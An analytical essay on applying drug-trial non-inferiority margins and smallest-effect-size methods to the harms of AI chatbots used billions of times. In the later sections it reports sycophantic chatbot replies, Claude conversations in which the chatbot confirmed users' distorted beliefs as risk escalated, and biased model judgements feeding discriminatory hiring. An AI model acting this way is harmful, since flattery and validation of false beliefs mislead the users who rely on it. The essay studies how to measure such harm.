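Even if every trial is sound, a series of approvals can lead to a drug that hardly works. Statisticians call this biocreep. Suppose 60% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover on drug A. Each new drug is compared with the one approved just before it, using 2,000 patients per group and a margin of 10 percentage points, and each trial happens to measure the true difference exactly:

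| New drug | Recovery rate | Comparator | Difference | Upper limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 74% | A (80%) | 6 points | 8.6 points | Yes |
| C | 68% | B (74%) | 6 points | 8.8 points | Yes |
| D | 62% | C (68%) | 6 points | 9.0 points | Yes |

Drug D is 18 points worse than drug A and only 2 points better than no treatment, but it passed the same test as the others.

The mistake was keeping the margin at 10 points while the comparators got worse. Ten points was half of drug A's effect but more than all of drug C's, so a drug that did nothing could pass against C in a large enough trial. If regulators had required each drug to keep half of its comparator's effect, the margin against drug B would have been 7 points and drug C would have failed.

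The FDA requires a comparator with a well-defined effect, preferably shown in placebo-controlled trials, and drug B was never tested against a placebo. For trials that measure how much worse one drug is than another, or test whether it is less safe, the EMA usually wants the best available treatment as the comparator. Either rule would have brought drug A back into the later trials.

### How much loss is acceptable?

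M2 is harder to defend than M1 because it can't be found in any data set. In trials of heart drugs, M2 is usually half of M1. The FDA admits that it chose this partly for convenience, since keeping 60% or more of the effect would require impractically large trials. For antibiotics, which have much larger effects, the usual margin is 10 to 15 percentage points. Drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". The final version gave no new definition, according to *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, from the trade publisher Citeline.

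The EMA is stricter about the reasons for a margin. It doesn't accept a fraction of the old drug's effect as a clinical justification, because losing half of a large benefit may be a serious loss. It wants companies to relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, and recommends consulting experts or patient representatives when clinical evidence is scarce. If a trial of a feasible size cannot rule out a loss that matters, the company should say so rather than choose a wider margin that the trial can meet.

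The two agencies also disagree about trade-offs. The FDA may allow a wider margin for a drug with fewer side effects. The EMA won't let a company widen the margin at the planning stage to account for advantages the company only expects, and considers them after the company has demonstrated them. The EMA's approach seems better for a suspected harm, since how much harm people should accept doesn't depend on how large a trial a company can afford, and a company can always think of advantages for its own product.

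As of March 2026, the FDA lists its 2016 guidance as final. The EMA's text will replace its guidelines from 2000 and 2005, but the EMA still listed it as a draft in August 2026, after the consultation had closed.

### A limit on harm: diabetes drugs and the heart

The FDA's 2016 guidance covers whether drugs work and explicitly leaves out safety. The closest precedent for a limit on harm is a rule the agency introduced in 2008 for drugs that lower blood sugar in type 2 diabetes.

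Companies got these drugs approved by showing that they lowered blood sugar, but several findings suggested that some might damage the heart. An early study had found cardiovascular deaths about two and a half times as common among patients on tolbutamide as among patients treated with diet alone, according to a background document the FDA (2018) prepared for its advisers. In pooled trials of muraglitazar, 1.47% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67% in the control groups. Then a 2007 analysis of 42 trials linked rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed drug, to a 43% higher risk of heart attack. *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes* (Krentz and Hompesch) calls the experience with rosiglitazone the main reason for the new rule.

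In July 2008, the FDA asked a committee of outside experts what limit would be reasonable. Most members favoured an upper confidence limit of between 1.2 and 1.4 for the ratio of cardiovascular risk on the new drug to the risk without it. In December, the agency published *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), which set two limits:

- Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8.
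- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could generally sell the drug but had to run a further trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3.

The FDA considered the estimated ratio as well as the upper limit. It wrote that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even with an upper limit below 1.8. The interval would then run from about 1.25 to 1.8, which is clear evidence of harm. The FDA also asked for a committee of independent experts to decide which events counted as heart attacks or strokes, without knowing which drug the patient had taken. It wanted trials to include older and sicker patients because they are more likely to take the drug once it is on the market. These patients also have more heart attacks, so a trial of a given size gives a more precise answer.

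The 1.3 limit required far more data than the 1.8 limit. The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of events, and with equal groups the standard error of its logarithm is roughly 2 divided by the square root of that number. If a drug has no effect, a company needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 610 to rule out 1.3. SUSTAIN-6, which tested semaglutide against the 1.8 limit before approval, was planned for at least 122 events and enrolled 3,297 patients. SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of saxagliptin, enrolled 16,492. Median follow-up was 2.1 years in both trials.

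By 2018, companies had completed eight such trials, and the FDA reported that none had shown increased cardiovascular risk. The rule was meant to detect harm, but in some trials, including SUSTAIN-6, patients on the new drug had fewer heart attacks, strokes and deaths. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, such results led the FDA to approve Jardiance and Victoza for reducing cardiovascular deaths.

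In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 rule and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), with no general limit on the risk ratio. The draft instead recommends that late-stage trials provide at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. It also recommends including at least 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have kidney or cardiovascular disease. The FDA may still ask for enough events to exclude a meaningful risk, but only if there is a specific concern. Its advisers had opposed a "one-size-fits-all approach", though they also wanted data on cardiovascular harms other than those caused by blocked arteries.

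Requiring a minimum number of patients is a weaker guarantee than requiring a margin. If one patient in 100 had an event each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and the same amount in a control group would produce about 80 events. With equal rates in the two groups, the upper confidence limit would be about 1.55, above the old margin of 1.3. The eight reassuring results may mean that the margin was unnecessary, or that it discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs. The completed trials can't show which, because they don't include drugs that companies abandoned early.

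Even the stricter limit was meant to rule out an "unacceptable" increase in risk, not to define a negligible one. If 20 in 1,000 patients have a heart attack or stroke each year, a ratio of 1.3 means six extra cases per 1,000 patients per year. The FDA weighed the remaining uncertainty against the benefits of treating diabetes.

### What carries over to AI systems

M1 makes up for a missing placebo group by relying on old trials that compared the established drug with a placebo. It does not carry over to chatbots, because web search has no such record. If a web search added 3 points of distress compared with doing nothing, a chatbot that was less than 2 points worse than a web search could add almost 5. However, researchers can usually leave some people without a chatbot, since this rarely denies them a life-saving treatment. A trial with three groups (chatbot, web search and neither) would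 measure both differences directly, without the constancy assumption.

Without a third group, constancy would be a serious problem. Search engines change, and some now show AI-written answers above their links, so a comparison from a few years ago is weak evidence about today's alternative. People in the comparison group can also open a chatbot on their own phones, which makes the groups look more alike, as happens when patients in a drug trial switch drugs. Distress has much in common with depression and anxiety, and even good trials of drugs for those conditions often miss real effects. A trial that finds no extra distress would therefore need some evidence that it could have detected an increase.

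Several parts of the 2008 diabetes rule would suit AI systems. An AI company could set one limit for release and a tighter one afterwards, include especially vulnerable people, and have independent experts judge possible cases of harm without knowing who used the chatbot. The EMA's draft also covers safety comparisons. It bases the margin on the acceptable increase in risk, and allows the comparator to be another treatment, a placebo or no treatment.

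The regulators' numerical margins do not transfer to AI interactions. Patients in the diabetes trials took their drug for years, so the measured risk included any harm that built up over hundreds of doses. If an interaction is one conversation, its margin is more like a margin for one tablet. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 web searches ended with someone taking a wrong dose of a medicine. A risk ratio of 1.3 would allow six more wrong doses per 10,000 conversations, or 600,000 more over a billion conversations.

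## How do researchers decide that an effect is too small to matter to a person?

Drug regulators can often base a margin on old placebo-controlled trials. Psychologists and pain researchers rarely have such trials for the outcomes they study, so they decide which effects are too small to matter in other ways. One is to ask people what they notice. The others rely on numbers that are easier to get, such as the spread of scores or the sample size.

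### Asking people what they notice

The anchor-based method compares the change in a person's score with the person's own account of whether anything has changed, which is called the anchor. Anvari and Lakens (2021), in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, applied this method from medicine to mood. They asked 775 people, Dutch students and British adults, to rate ten positive feelings, such as "excited", and ten negative ones, such as "upset", from 1 to 5. Two or five days later, the same people rated the feelings again and also said whether their emotions were much less, a little less, equally, a little more or much more negative compared with the first time. They answered the same question about positive emotions.

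Anvari and Lakens grouped people by their answers and calculated the average change in each group. Among the 160 people who felt "a little more negative", negative feelings had risen by 0.22 points. Among the 270 who felt "the same", they had fallen by 0.11 points, perhaps because people tend to give higher ratings the first time they fill in a questionnaire. The difference between the two groups, 0.33 points, is the estimate of the smallest increase people notice. It is about 8% of the scale's range. On the 0-to-100 distress scale in the earlier examples, 8% would be 8 points, four times the company's margin.

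It took a smaller change for people to notice an improvement than a decline. They felt a little less negative when their negative feelings fell by 0.21 points. They felt a little more positive when their positive feelings rose by 0.26 points, but a little less positive only when those feelings fell by 0.39. If the same is true of chatbots, users will report a small improvement more readily than an equally small harm.

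The method depends on memory. Someone comparing the two days would give weight to both, but the answers about negative emotions had a correlation of 0.27 with the second score and only −0.10 with the first, so people may partly have been reporting how they felt at the time. The answers' correlation with the change in score was 0.42, below the 0.5 that some specialists consider the minimum. The 0.33 is an average. Many people who noticed a change had changed by less, and some had changed in the opposite direction to the one they reported. Anvari and Lakens advise researchers to repeat the exercise with their own questionnaire and population instead of copying the 0.33.

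Pain researchers have used anchors for much longer, and their results vary widely. The 9 mm limit for back pain in Harms and Lakens's example is anchor-based, although the source they cite for it is a review of treatments for hip and knee arthritis. *Short-term effect after soft tissue manipulation session on subjective and objective parameters*, a trial with office workers who had chronic back pain, lists other published limits of 10 to 20 mm on the same 100 mm scale. The highest are for long-lasting back pain.

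*Pain relief that matters to patients* (Olsen, Bjerre and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 37 studies of acute pain, with 8,479 patients, and found that the smallest reduction in pain that mattered to patients ranged from 8 to 40 mm. Some of the variation came from differences between patients. In the seven studies with individual patient data available, people who started with more pain needed a larger reduction before they felt any relief, although the reduction was similar as a percentage of their starting pain.

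The smallest change that matters to patients depends partly on how researchers calculate it. One study of 54 people with acute back pain produced a limit of 34 mm from the average improvement among patients who called themselves "slightly improved". The same study produced a limit of 10 mm from the cut-off that best separated patients who reported an improvement from those who did not.

The higher limit is stricter for a treatment, which has to achieve more before it counts as useful, but more lenient for a harm. If an AI physiotherapy coach made people's back pain 20 mm worse, the harm would be twice the lower limit but negligible by the higher one.

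An anchor describes a change in one person, but a trial usually compares group averages. An average increase of 2 points in distress could mean 2 points for everyone, which hardly anyone would notice, or 20 points for one user in ten and no change for the rest. A trial that uses an anchor-based margin should therefore also compare how many people in each group got worse by more than the margin.

### Using the spread of scores

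Distribution-based methods set the limit at some fraction of the standard deviation, without asking patients. In Anvari and Lakens's data, negative feelings had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Half of that is 0.35, very close to the anchor-based estimate of 0.33, while a fifth is 0.14. The spread of scores doesn't show which fraction is right, and half looks right here only because there is an anchor-based estimate to compare it with.

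Some researchers combine the two methods. The review *Utility of unidimensional and functional pain assessment tools in adult postoperative patients* cites a combined estimate of 9.9 mm for pain after several types of surgery. Another study in the review found limits about twice as high, at 19 mm after hip replacement and 23 mm after knee replacement.

A related approach uses the smallest change that a questionnaire can distinguish from its own measurement error. This is useful when planning a study but is a poor limit for a harm, because a company could make its chatbot look safer by choosing a cruder questionnaire. Setting the limit at a fraction of the standard deviation has a similar problem, since recruiting a more varied group of people raises the limit.

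### Falling back on convention

When researchers have neither anchors nor earlier data, they often use the benchmarks of the statistician Jacob Cohen, who called a standardised mean difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Anvari and Lakens point out that Cohen described these as "arbitrary conventions" for use when there was no better basis.

Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 30,431 people in 43 countries, some in 2019 and the rest in the first months of the pandemic. They were testing a theory that societies become "tighter", meaning that their norms become stronger, when they face a collective threat. Tightness instead fell slightly, from 1.90 to 1.81. To judge whether the fall was big enough to matter, they needed a smallest effect size of interest. They found no substantive basis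 for choosing one, because the only comparable international data were in a form they could not use. They settled on d = 0.10, which they described as a small effect, and reported that they had chosen it after finishing their main analyses.

For tightness, the limit of d = 0.10 is 0.08 points. The raw fall of 0.09 points (d = 0.11) was slightly larger. After adjustment for age, gender, student status, city and country, the estimated fall was 0.028 points, with a confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.047. This interval lies inside the limit, so Andrighetto and colleagues classed the change as equivalent to zero. The adjusted figure is fairer if the two surveys reached different kinds of people, but the raw figure would not have supported that conclusion.

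The verdict also depends on the convention. Andrighetto and colleagues cite Cohen for their limit of d = 0.1, but 0.1 is his benchmark for a small correlation, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2, so their limit is stricter than the convention they cite. With an even stricter limit of d = 0.05, or 0.04 points, the result would have been inconclusive, because the interval extends to 0.047 points. Lakens mentions a proposal that replication studies should use limits of 0.1 or even 0.05, which he considers unfair because the original studies don't have to make any specific prediction. Nobody knows whether a change of 0.04 or 0.08 points in tightness makes any difference to people's lives, so researchers can't choose between these limits on the merits.

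Researchers also sometimes borrow a threshold from research on other illnesses. Gerlinger, Schumacher and colleagues (2010), in *Defining a minimal clinically important difference for endometriosis-associated pelvic pain*, noted that recent non-inferiority trials had used a margin of 15 mm for pelvic pain. The margin came from other chronic conditions, and nobody had checked it in women with endometriosis. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025), a review of psychological studies that tested against a smallest effect size of interest, found that many gave no adequate justification for it. In some, the researchers had chosen it after collecting the data, and in others it was unclear when they had chosen it.

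### What a study could have detected

Lakens describes a rule from Uri Simonsohn for replication studies, which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the original study had 60 people in two equal groups, the margin is d = 0.4. If a replication rules out an effect that large, the original study was too small to detect the effect reliably, which casts doubt on its finding. The replication needs only 2.5 times as many people as the original.

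The rule is good for judging an earlier study, but it can't show whether an effect matters. The smaller the original study, the larger the effects that count as too small. If the first study of a chatbot's effect on distress had 30 people per group, the margin would be 8 points. With 1,000 per group, it would be about 1.4 points.

Researchers can also base the threshold on the sample available. Lakens calculates that a study with 100 people per group has an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within d = ±0.41 if there is truly no effect. He suggests using this margin when there is no theoretical or practical reason to choose another. *Sample Size Justification* (2023) lists limited resources among six justifications for a sample size, and advises researchers to work out which effects their data could reject. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends a similar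 calculation for ordinary significance tests, which finds the smallest observed effect that could be significant. With 100 people per group, this is about d = 0.28, so someone who plans such a study accepts in advance that an observed effect of 0.2 will not be significant.

Lakens defends this approach as honest. Readers can see that a study with a margin of 0.41 rules out only large effects, and anyone interested in smaller ones can run a bigger study. He accepts that the result does not show the effect is too small to matter to anyone. The approach is reasonable for a theory in psychology, where little is lost if the bigger study comes years later. For a suspected harm, the EMA's objection to widening a margin to suit a feasible trial is a better guide, since people would be using the chatbot in the meantime.

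Applied to the distress scale from the earlier examples, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the methods give these limits:

| Basis for the limit | d | Points of distress |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.50 | 10 |
| Smallest increase people noticed, carried over from the mood questionnaire | 0.41 | 8 |
| What a trial with 100 people per group can test | 0.41 | 8 |
| 33% power of an earlier study with 30 people per group | 0.40 | 8 |
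| Cohen's small effect | 0.20 | 4 |
| Limit in the 43-country study | 0.10 | 2 |
| 33% power of an earlier study with 1,000 people per group | 0.07 | 1.4 |

The three limits of 8 points agree only by chance, since two of them would change with the number of participants. If a very large trial found that a chatbot added almost exactly 3 points of distress, the harm would be negligible by the first five limits but not by the last two.

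### Do small effects matter when they repeat?

Many effects in psychology are small by Cohen's benchmarks. Robert Abelson (1985), David Funder and Daniel Ozer (2019), and Friedrich Götz, Samuel Gosling and Jason Rentfrow (2022) argued that this is no reason to dismiss them. A study usually measures the effect of a single exposure, but in everyday life the same person may be exposed many times, and so may millions of others.

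Laboratory studies of stereotypes typically measure how one person's low expectations affect someone else's behaviour, but a person who faces a stereotype in daily life meets many people who share it. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages encouraging people to vote affected the people who saw them and their close friends.

*Not all effects are indispensable* (Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, 2023) takes both examples from earlier work and agrees that effects can grow in these ways, but objects that researchers have started to assume they do. Of the 48 publications that had cited Götz and his co-authors by February 2022, 31 cited them to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered any argument against its importance. Another reply, *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, warns that the argument could become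 a "blanket justification" for any small effect.

Anvari and colleagues list several ways an effect can shrink outside the laboratory. People may get used to it, resist it once they notice it, or return to their usual mood, as they often do after a change in circumstances. The effect may also depend on the setting. A US programme to improve marriages, based on research with middle-class couples, was introduced for poorer couples at eight sites. It helped at one, made no difference at six and did harm at the other.

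Suppose one conversation with a chatbot adds half a point of distress, and someone talks to it every day. If none of the distress fades, the person will be 50 points more distressed after 100 days. If half of the accumulated distress fades each night, the total increase, measured right after each conversation, levels off at 1 point. A trial of a single conversation would find the same half-point in both cases, so Anvari and colleagues are right that repetition has to be tested. Here a two-week trial would be enough to tell the cases apart, because the predicted increases would be 7 points and 1 point.

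Their reply is weaker when the harm is spread over different people. The thousand extra wrong doses in the earlier example would happen whether or not any individual gets used to the chatbot, because the harm doesn't depend on an effect building up in one person. It is still uncertain whether the rate found in a study holds in ordinary use, where a pharmacist or a relative may catch the mistake, or users may be more careless than trial volunteers.

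Researchers also need evidence to call an effect *unimportant*, and for harms this is the more important requirement. Anvari and colleagues want them to name the mechanisms that would weaken the effect and explain why these would outweigh the ones that would strengthen it. By this standard, a company can't dismiss half a point of distress just because it is small. It would have to show that the distress fades between conversations, for instance by measuring it again the next day.

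None of the limits in the table takes repetition or scale into account. Anvari and Lakens accept that effects too small for people to notice can still be important, and suggest judging them by other criteria, such as a comparison of costs and benefits. Scale can make a large difference. If distress scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, about 2.3% of people score above 80. If a chatbot added 8 points to everyone's score, roughly the smallest change people notice on average, that share would rise to 5.5%. Among 100,000 users, that is about 3,200 more people with very high distress. Even the company's margin of 2 points would allow about 600 more.

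With 100 million users, it would allow about 600,000 more, and all the methods would still give the same limit, because none of them uses the number of people exposed. A margin for a whole population has to start from the total acceptable harm.

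## How small must the effect be when billions of interactions are counted?

A regulator or the company can set the margin for one interaction by first stating the most extra harm it would accept from a whole deployment over a given period. It then divides this total harm allowance by the number of interactions in that period. An interaction here means one user message plus the chatbot's reply, not a whole conversation, because OpenAI has published a count of messages for ChatGPT. The allowances below are illustrative round numbers.

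### Harmful events

If each message raises the chance of a harmful event by δ compared with the alternative, then N messages cause N × δ extra events on average. To stay within an allowance of A events, δ can be no larger than:

margin = A ÷ N

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. That rate is about 936 billion messages a year. If we allow 100 extra serious events a year, such as hospital admissions after wrong advice about a medicine, the margin is 100 ÷ 936 billion, or about one event per 10 billion messages. For each user, this is an added risk of about 1 in 7 million per year.

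The margin is tiny mainly because N is so large. Even an allowance of a million serious events a year, which nobody would accept, would permit only about one event per million messages. The earlier example of one extra wrong dose per million conversations, which no user would notice, far exceeds the limit. If conversations averaged ten messages, it would mean about 94,000 extra wrong doses a year.

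By December 2026, ChatGPT had grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If each user sends about 26 messages a week, as in 2025, the total is 31 billion a week and the margin falls to one event per 16 billion messages. The real total may be higher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, although the many new users pull the average down.

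The margin is an average over all messages, and most messages, such as requests to shorten an email, carry almost no risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 9 million messages a week at the 2025 volume. If all the serious events came from these messages, the same allowance would permit one event per 4.7 million of them, a margin 2,000 times larger. A company that can identify the risky messages therefore has a much easier limit to test, even though the total harm allowed is the same.

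The period matters too, because a company can change its chatbot for all users on the same day. If a faulty update caused one serious event per 100 million messages and the company withdrew it after a week, it would have caused about 180 extra events, almost twice the allowance for the year.

### Scores on a questionnaire

Distress is a score rather than an event, so the allowance needs a different form. One option is to limit how many more people score above a clinical cutoff, the score at which a clinician would normally investigate further. The distress scale in the earlier examples has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. If its scores followed a bell curve, 10% of people would score above 66.

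If a year of chatbot use raises everyone's score by d standard deviations, the only people who cross the cutoff are those who were less than d below it. On a graph of the scores, they form a thin strip of width d, and its height is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. This gives:

extra people above the cutoff ≈ users × height of the curve × d

At a cutoff that 10% of people exceed, the height of the standard normal curve is 0.1755. Multiplying that height by a shift of d = 0.001 and by 1.2 billion users shows that the shift would move about 210,000 people over the cutoff. The shift is 0.02 points on the distress scale, a hundredth of the company's margin.

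Now suppose the allowance is 1,000 extra people. Solving for d gives:

d = 1,000 ÷ (1.2 billion × 0.1755) ≈ 0.000005

This is about 0.0001 points of distress. The strictest limit in the earlier comparison of methods, d = 0.07, is about 15,000 times as large. The company's margin of 2 points would allow about 22 million more people above the cutoff. (The formula gives 21 million, because it is exact only for very small shifts.)

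The result also depends on the cutoff. Only 2.3% of people score above 80 points, and the curve is lower there, so with that cutoff d = 0.001 moves about 65,000 people across it instead of 210,000. The margin for an allowance of 1,000 people is then about three times as large. Counting only the most distressed people therefore loosens the limit on the average effect, unless the allowance for them is smaller.

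The formula assumes that the chatbot affects everyone equally, but only the effect on people near the cutoff matters. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that an average can hide a harmed subgroup. They cite research in which social media use was associated with better moods for some adolescents and worse moods for others. If people near the cutoff react five times as strongly as the average user, the margin for the average effect must be one-fifth as large, about 0.000001.

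Hardly any of the 1,000 people would notice the change that took them over the cutoff, so whether this total is a sensible measure of harm depends partly on whether tiny harms should be added up.

### From a year of use to one message

The limit of 0.000005 applies to the total effect of a year's use. To turn it into a margin for one message, we need an assumption about how the effects of repeated messages combine in one person (the accumulation assumption).

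*Position* (2026), a paper on how developers should train AI systems, argues that small nudges away from accuracy "compound across the population" when people use AI billions of times a day. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a chatbot that flattered its users in 1% of replies would send 180 million flattering replies a week. But that total doesn't show that any one user's beliefs drift further with each flattering reply, which depends on how long the effect lasts.

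A simple model covers a range of possibilities. Let δ be the effect of one message and s the share of the accumulated effect that survives until the next message. Right after the nth message, the total is:

total = δ × (1 + s + s² + … + sⁿ⁻¹)

If nothing fades, s is 1 and the total is n × δ. If everything fades before the next message, s is 0 and the total is never more than δ. In between, it climbs for a while and levels off at δ ÷ (1 − s). The average of 26 messages a week in 2025 comes to about 1,340 a year, so 1,000 is a reasonable round number for n. The yearly limit then gives these margins:

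| Between one message and the next | Total after 1,000 messages | Margin for one message, in billionths of a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 1,000 × δ | 5 |
| 1% fades (half gone in about 25 days) | 100 × δ | 47 |
| 5% fades (half gone in about 5 days) | 20 × δ | 240 |
| Everything fades | δ | 4,700 |

The answer differs by a factor of 1,000 between the first and last rows, and by a factor of five between the two middle rows. Any margin for a single message is therefore no more reliable than the evidence on how effects fade.

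Psychologists disagree about which row is typical. Funder and Ozer argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.10, is very small for a single event but may have consequences "in the not-very-long run". A reply, *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs*, accepts this but cautions against extrapolating too far from the data. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* re-examines Abelson's original argument for accumulation and concludes that it depends on assumptions psychological research is unlikely to meet. Small violations of these assumptions can greatly change the long-run effect, and may make it smaller than the effect on a single occasion, even if people don't get used to the exposure.

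Effects can also level off because there is little left to change. Anvari and colleagues mention a 1969 experiment in which Stanley Milgram had groups of people stop and stare at an empty sky. More passers-by looked up as the group grew to five, but larger groups, of up to fifteen, added little. This pattern roughly fits the third row of the table. But if each new message has less effect than the last and none of the earlier effect fades, distress stays at the higher level after a person stops using the chatbot. Researchers who measured distress only during use could not tell this apart from an effect that would fade within days.

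The first row may not be the worst case. If each message had 0.1% more effect than the one before and nothing faded, the total after 1,000 messages would be about 1,700 × δ. Some researchers expect effects to grow this way. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that replies which look harmless individually can gradually shape a person's decisions or create dependence.

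The best evidence of escalation comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They looked for conversations that could distort users' view of reality, and sorted 7,200 with at least a moderate risk of this into 132 groups. In most groups, the risk grew as the conversation went on, often because users sought confirmation and built on it. This shows escalation in what users and the chatbot wrote within one conversation, but not how much users' beliefs changed or whether the change lasted until the next day.

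For a suspected harm, it seems reasonable to start from the first row and let a company use a looser row once it has measured how quickly the effect fades. No trial could detect an effect of a few billionths of a standard deviation, so the company would have to measure fading on effects much larger than the margin and assume that tiny effects fade at the same rate.

Events such as wrong doses add up whether or not any effect lasts. Counting them requires an assumption about accumulation only if earlier messages change the risk of later ones, for instance because users come to trust the advice more and stop checking it.

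### Severe and mild harms

An allowance of 100 serious events leaves out milder harm. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, gives three examples of social harm at scale: a teenager's suicide, a professional's short-term psychosis, and users who become slightly more isolated from their families. Including all three in one allowance requires giving each a severity weight.

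Suppose a death counts as 1 unit of harm, an episode of psychosis as 0.1, and a month of slightly greater isolation as one millionth, and the allowance is 100 units a year. A chatbot that caused 20 deaths, 300 episodes of psychosis and 40 million months of slight isolation in a year would use 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 units and pass. If the weight for isolation were two millionths, the total would be 20 + 30 + 80 = 130 units and it would fail. Few people could say whether a month of slight isolation is one millionth or two millionths as bad as a death, but the verdict depends on it because the harm is so common.

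Separate allowances for each kind of harm avoid explicit weights, but whoever sets them still has to decide how many cases of one harm are as acceptable as a single case of another. The allowances can also add up to more than anyone intended. If a company tests for 20 kinds of serious event and each has an allowance of 100 a year, it could cause almost 2,000 events a year in total and pass every test.

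Researchers also have to tell severe cases from milder ones. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations on four levels, from none to severe, and more than 95% of their automatic ratings were within one level of the human ones. This standard is good enough for describing broad patterns, but it accepts a severe case rated as moderate. If a severe case has a hundred times the weight of a moderate one, such errors could decide whether a chatbot passes.

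### Gross harm and net harm

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted view of reality, for example by acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an underestimate, because people who later regret following the advice may never return to say so. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume they assume for a large chatbot, that rate would mean about 17.5 million such conversations a year. An allowance of 100 events a year would permit one in 365 million conversations, so the observed rate is about 175,000 times the margin. The observed rate also includes any cases the chatbot did not cause.

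This doesn't mean the chatbot exceeds the margin by that factor. In the conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, the chatbot most often confirmed what the user already believed. Some of these users would have found the same confirmation on a forum or from a friend, and many of the beliefs would have had no serious consequences. OpenAI's figures on suicidal messages have the same limitation, because people also have suicidal thoughts without a chatbot. Estimating the per-interaction effect requires a comparator, which neither set of figures has.

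Even when researchers know which events a chatbot caused, they have to decide whether to subtract the ones it prevented. Suppose its bad medical advice causes 300 serious events a year, while its good advice prevents 250 others by sending people to hospital in time. The net harm is 50 events, half the allowance of 100, but the gross harm is three times the allowance.

A randomised trial measures net harm, because it compares the total number of events in each group and can't show which individuals would have been fine without the chatbot. To estimate gross harm, experts have to examine individual cases, as the committees in the diabetes trials did, and also judge what each person would have done without the chatbot. Net harm is therefore easier to test against a margin. Gross harm still matters, though, because the 300 people harmed are not the 250 who were helped, and the company may be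 able to prevent many of the 300 cases without losing the benefit.

For some outcomes, the net effect may be a benefit. Li and colleagues mention studies in which, over a week of use, people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion, and they point out that repetition can strengthen learning as well as harm. A company might also want to offset harm in one area with benefits in another, such as time saved. User satisfaction would be a poor choice of benefit, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

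Harm can also reach people who never use the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model's biased judgement and makes a discriminatory hiring decision. Neither a distress questionnaire nor a trial that follows only users would detect this harm, so whoever sets an allowance for the whole deployment needs to specify whether it covers such people.

### Absolute and relative limits

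The diabetes rule limited a ratio of risks, while the margins above are absolute numbers of extra cases. When an outcome is common and the population is very large, even a ratio close to 1 can allow many extra cases. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 1.2 billion users, this would be 1.8 million people a week. Suppose the same number would have made such plans without ChatGPT. A risk ratio of 1.3, the stricter of the FDA's two limits, would allow 540,000 more people a week. A ratio of 1.01 would still allow 18,000. To allow no more than 1,000, the ratio would have to be below about 1.0006.

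Ratios have a practical advantage when outcomes are hard to detect. If researchers miss half of the cases in both groups, the difference between the groups halves, but the ratio stays the same. OpenAI says its own estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Researchers could therefore test a ratio if they first derive its limit from an absolute allowance and the best estimate of how common the outcome is.

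### The same model at a large firm and a small one

If the number of harmful events allowed per year is fixed, a chatbot can fail just because more people use it. Chatterji and colleagues report that consumer accounts sent ChatGPT 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025. At those rates, an allowance of 100 events a year gives a margin of one event per 1.6 billion messages in 2024 and one per 9.6 billion in 2025. A model that caused one event per 5 billion messages would have passed at the 2024 rate, with 33 events a year, and failed at the 2025 rate, with 192.

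Growth over a longer period also lowers the margin for scores. A table compiled by the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), lists ChatGPT's weekly users as 100 million in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. If 1,000 extra people were allowed above the cutoff, the margin would have fallen from d = 0.00006 to d = 0.000005.

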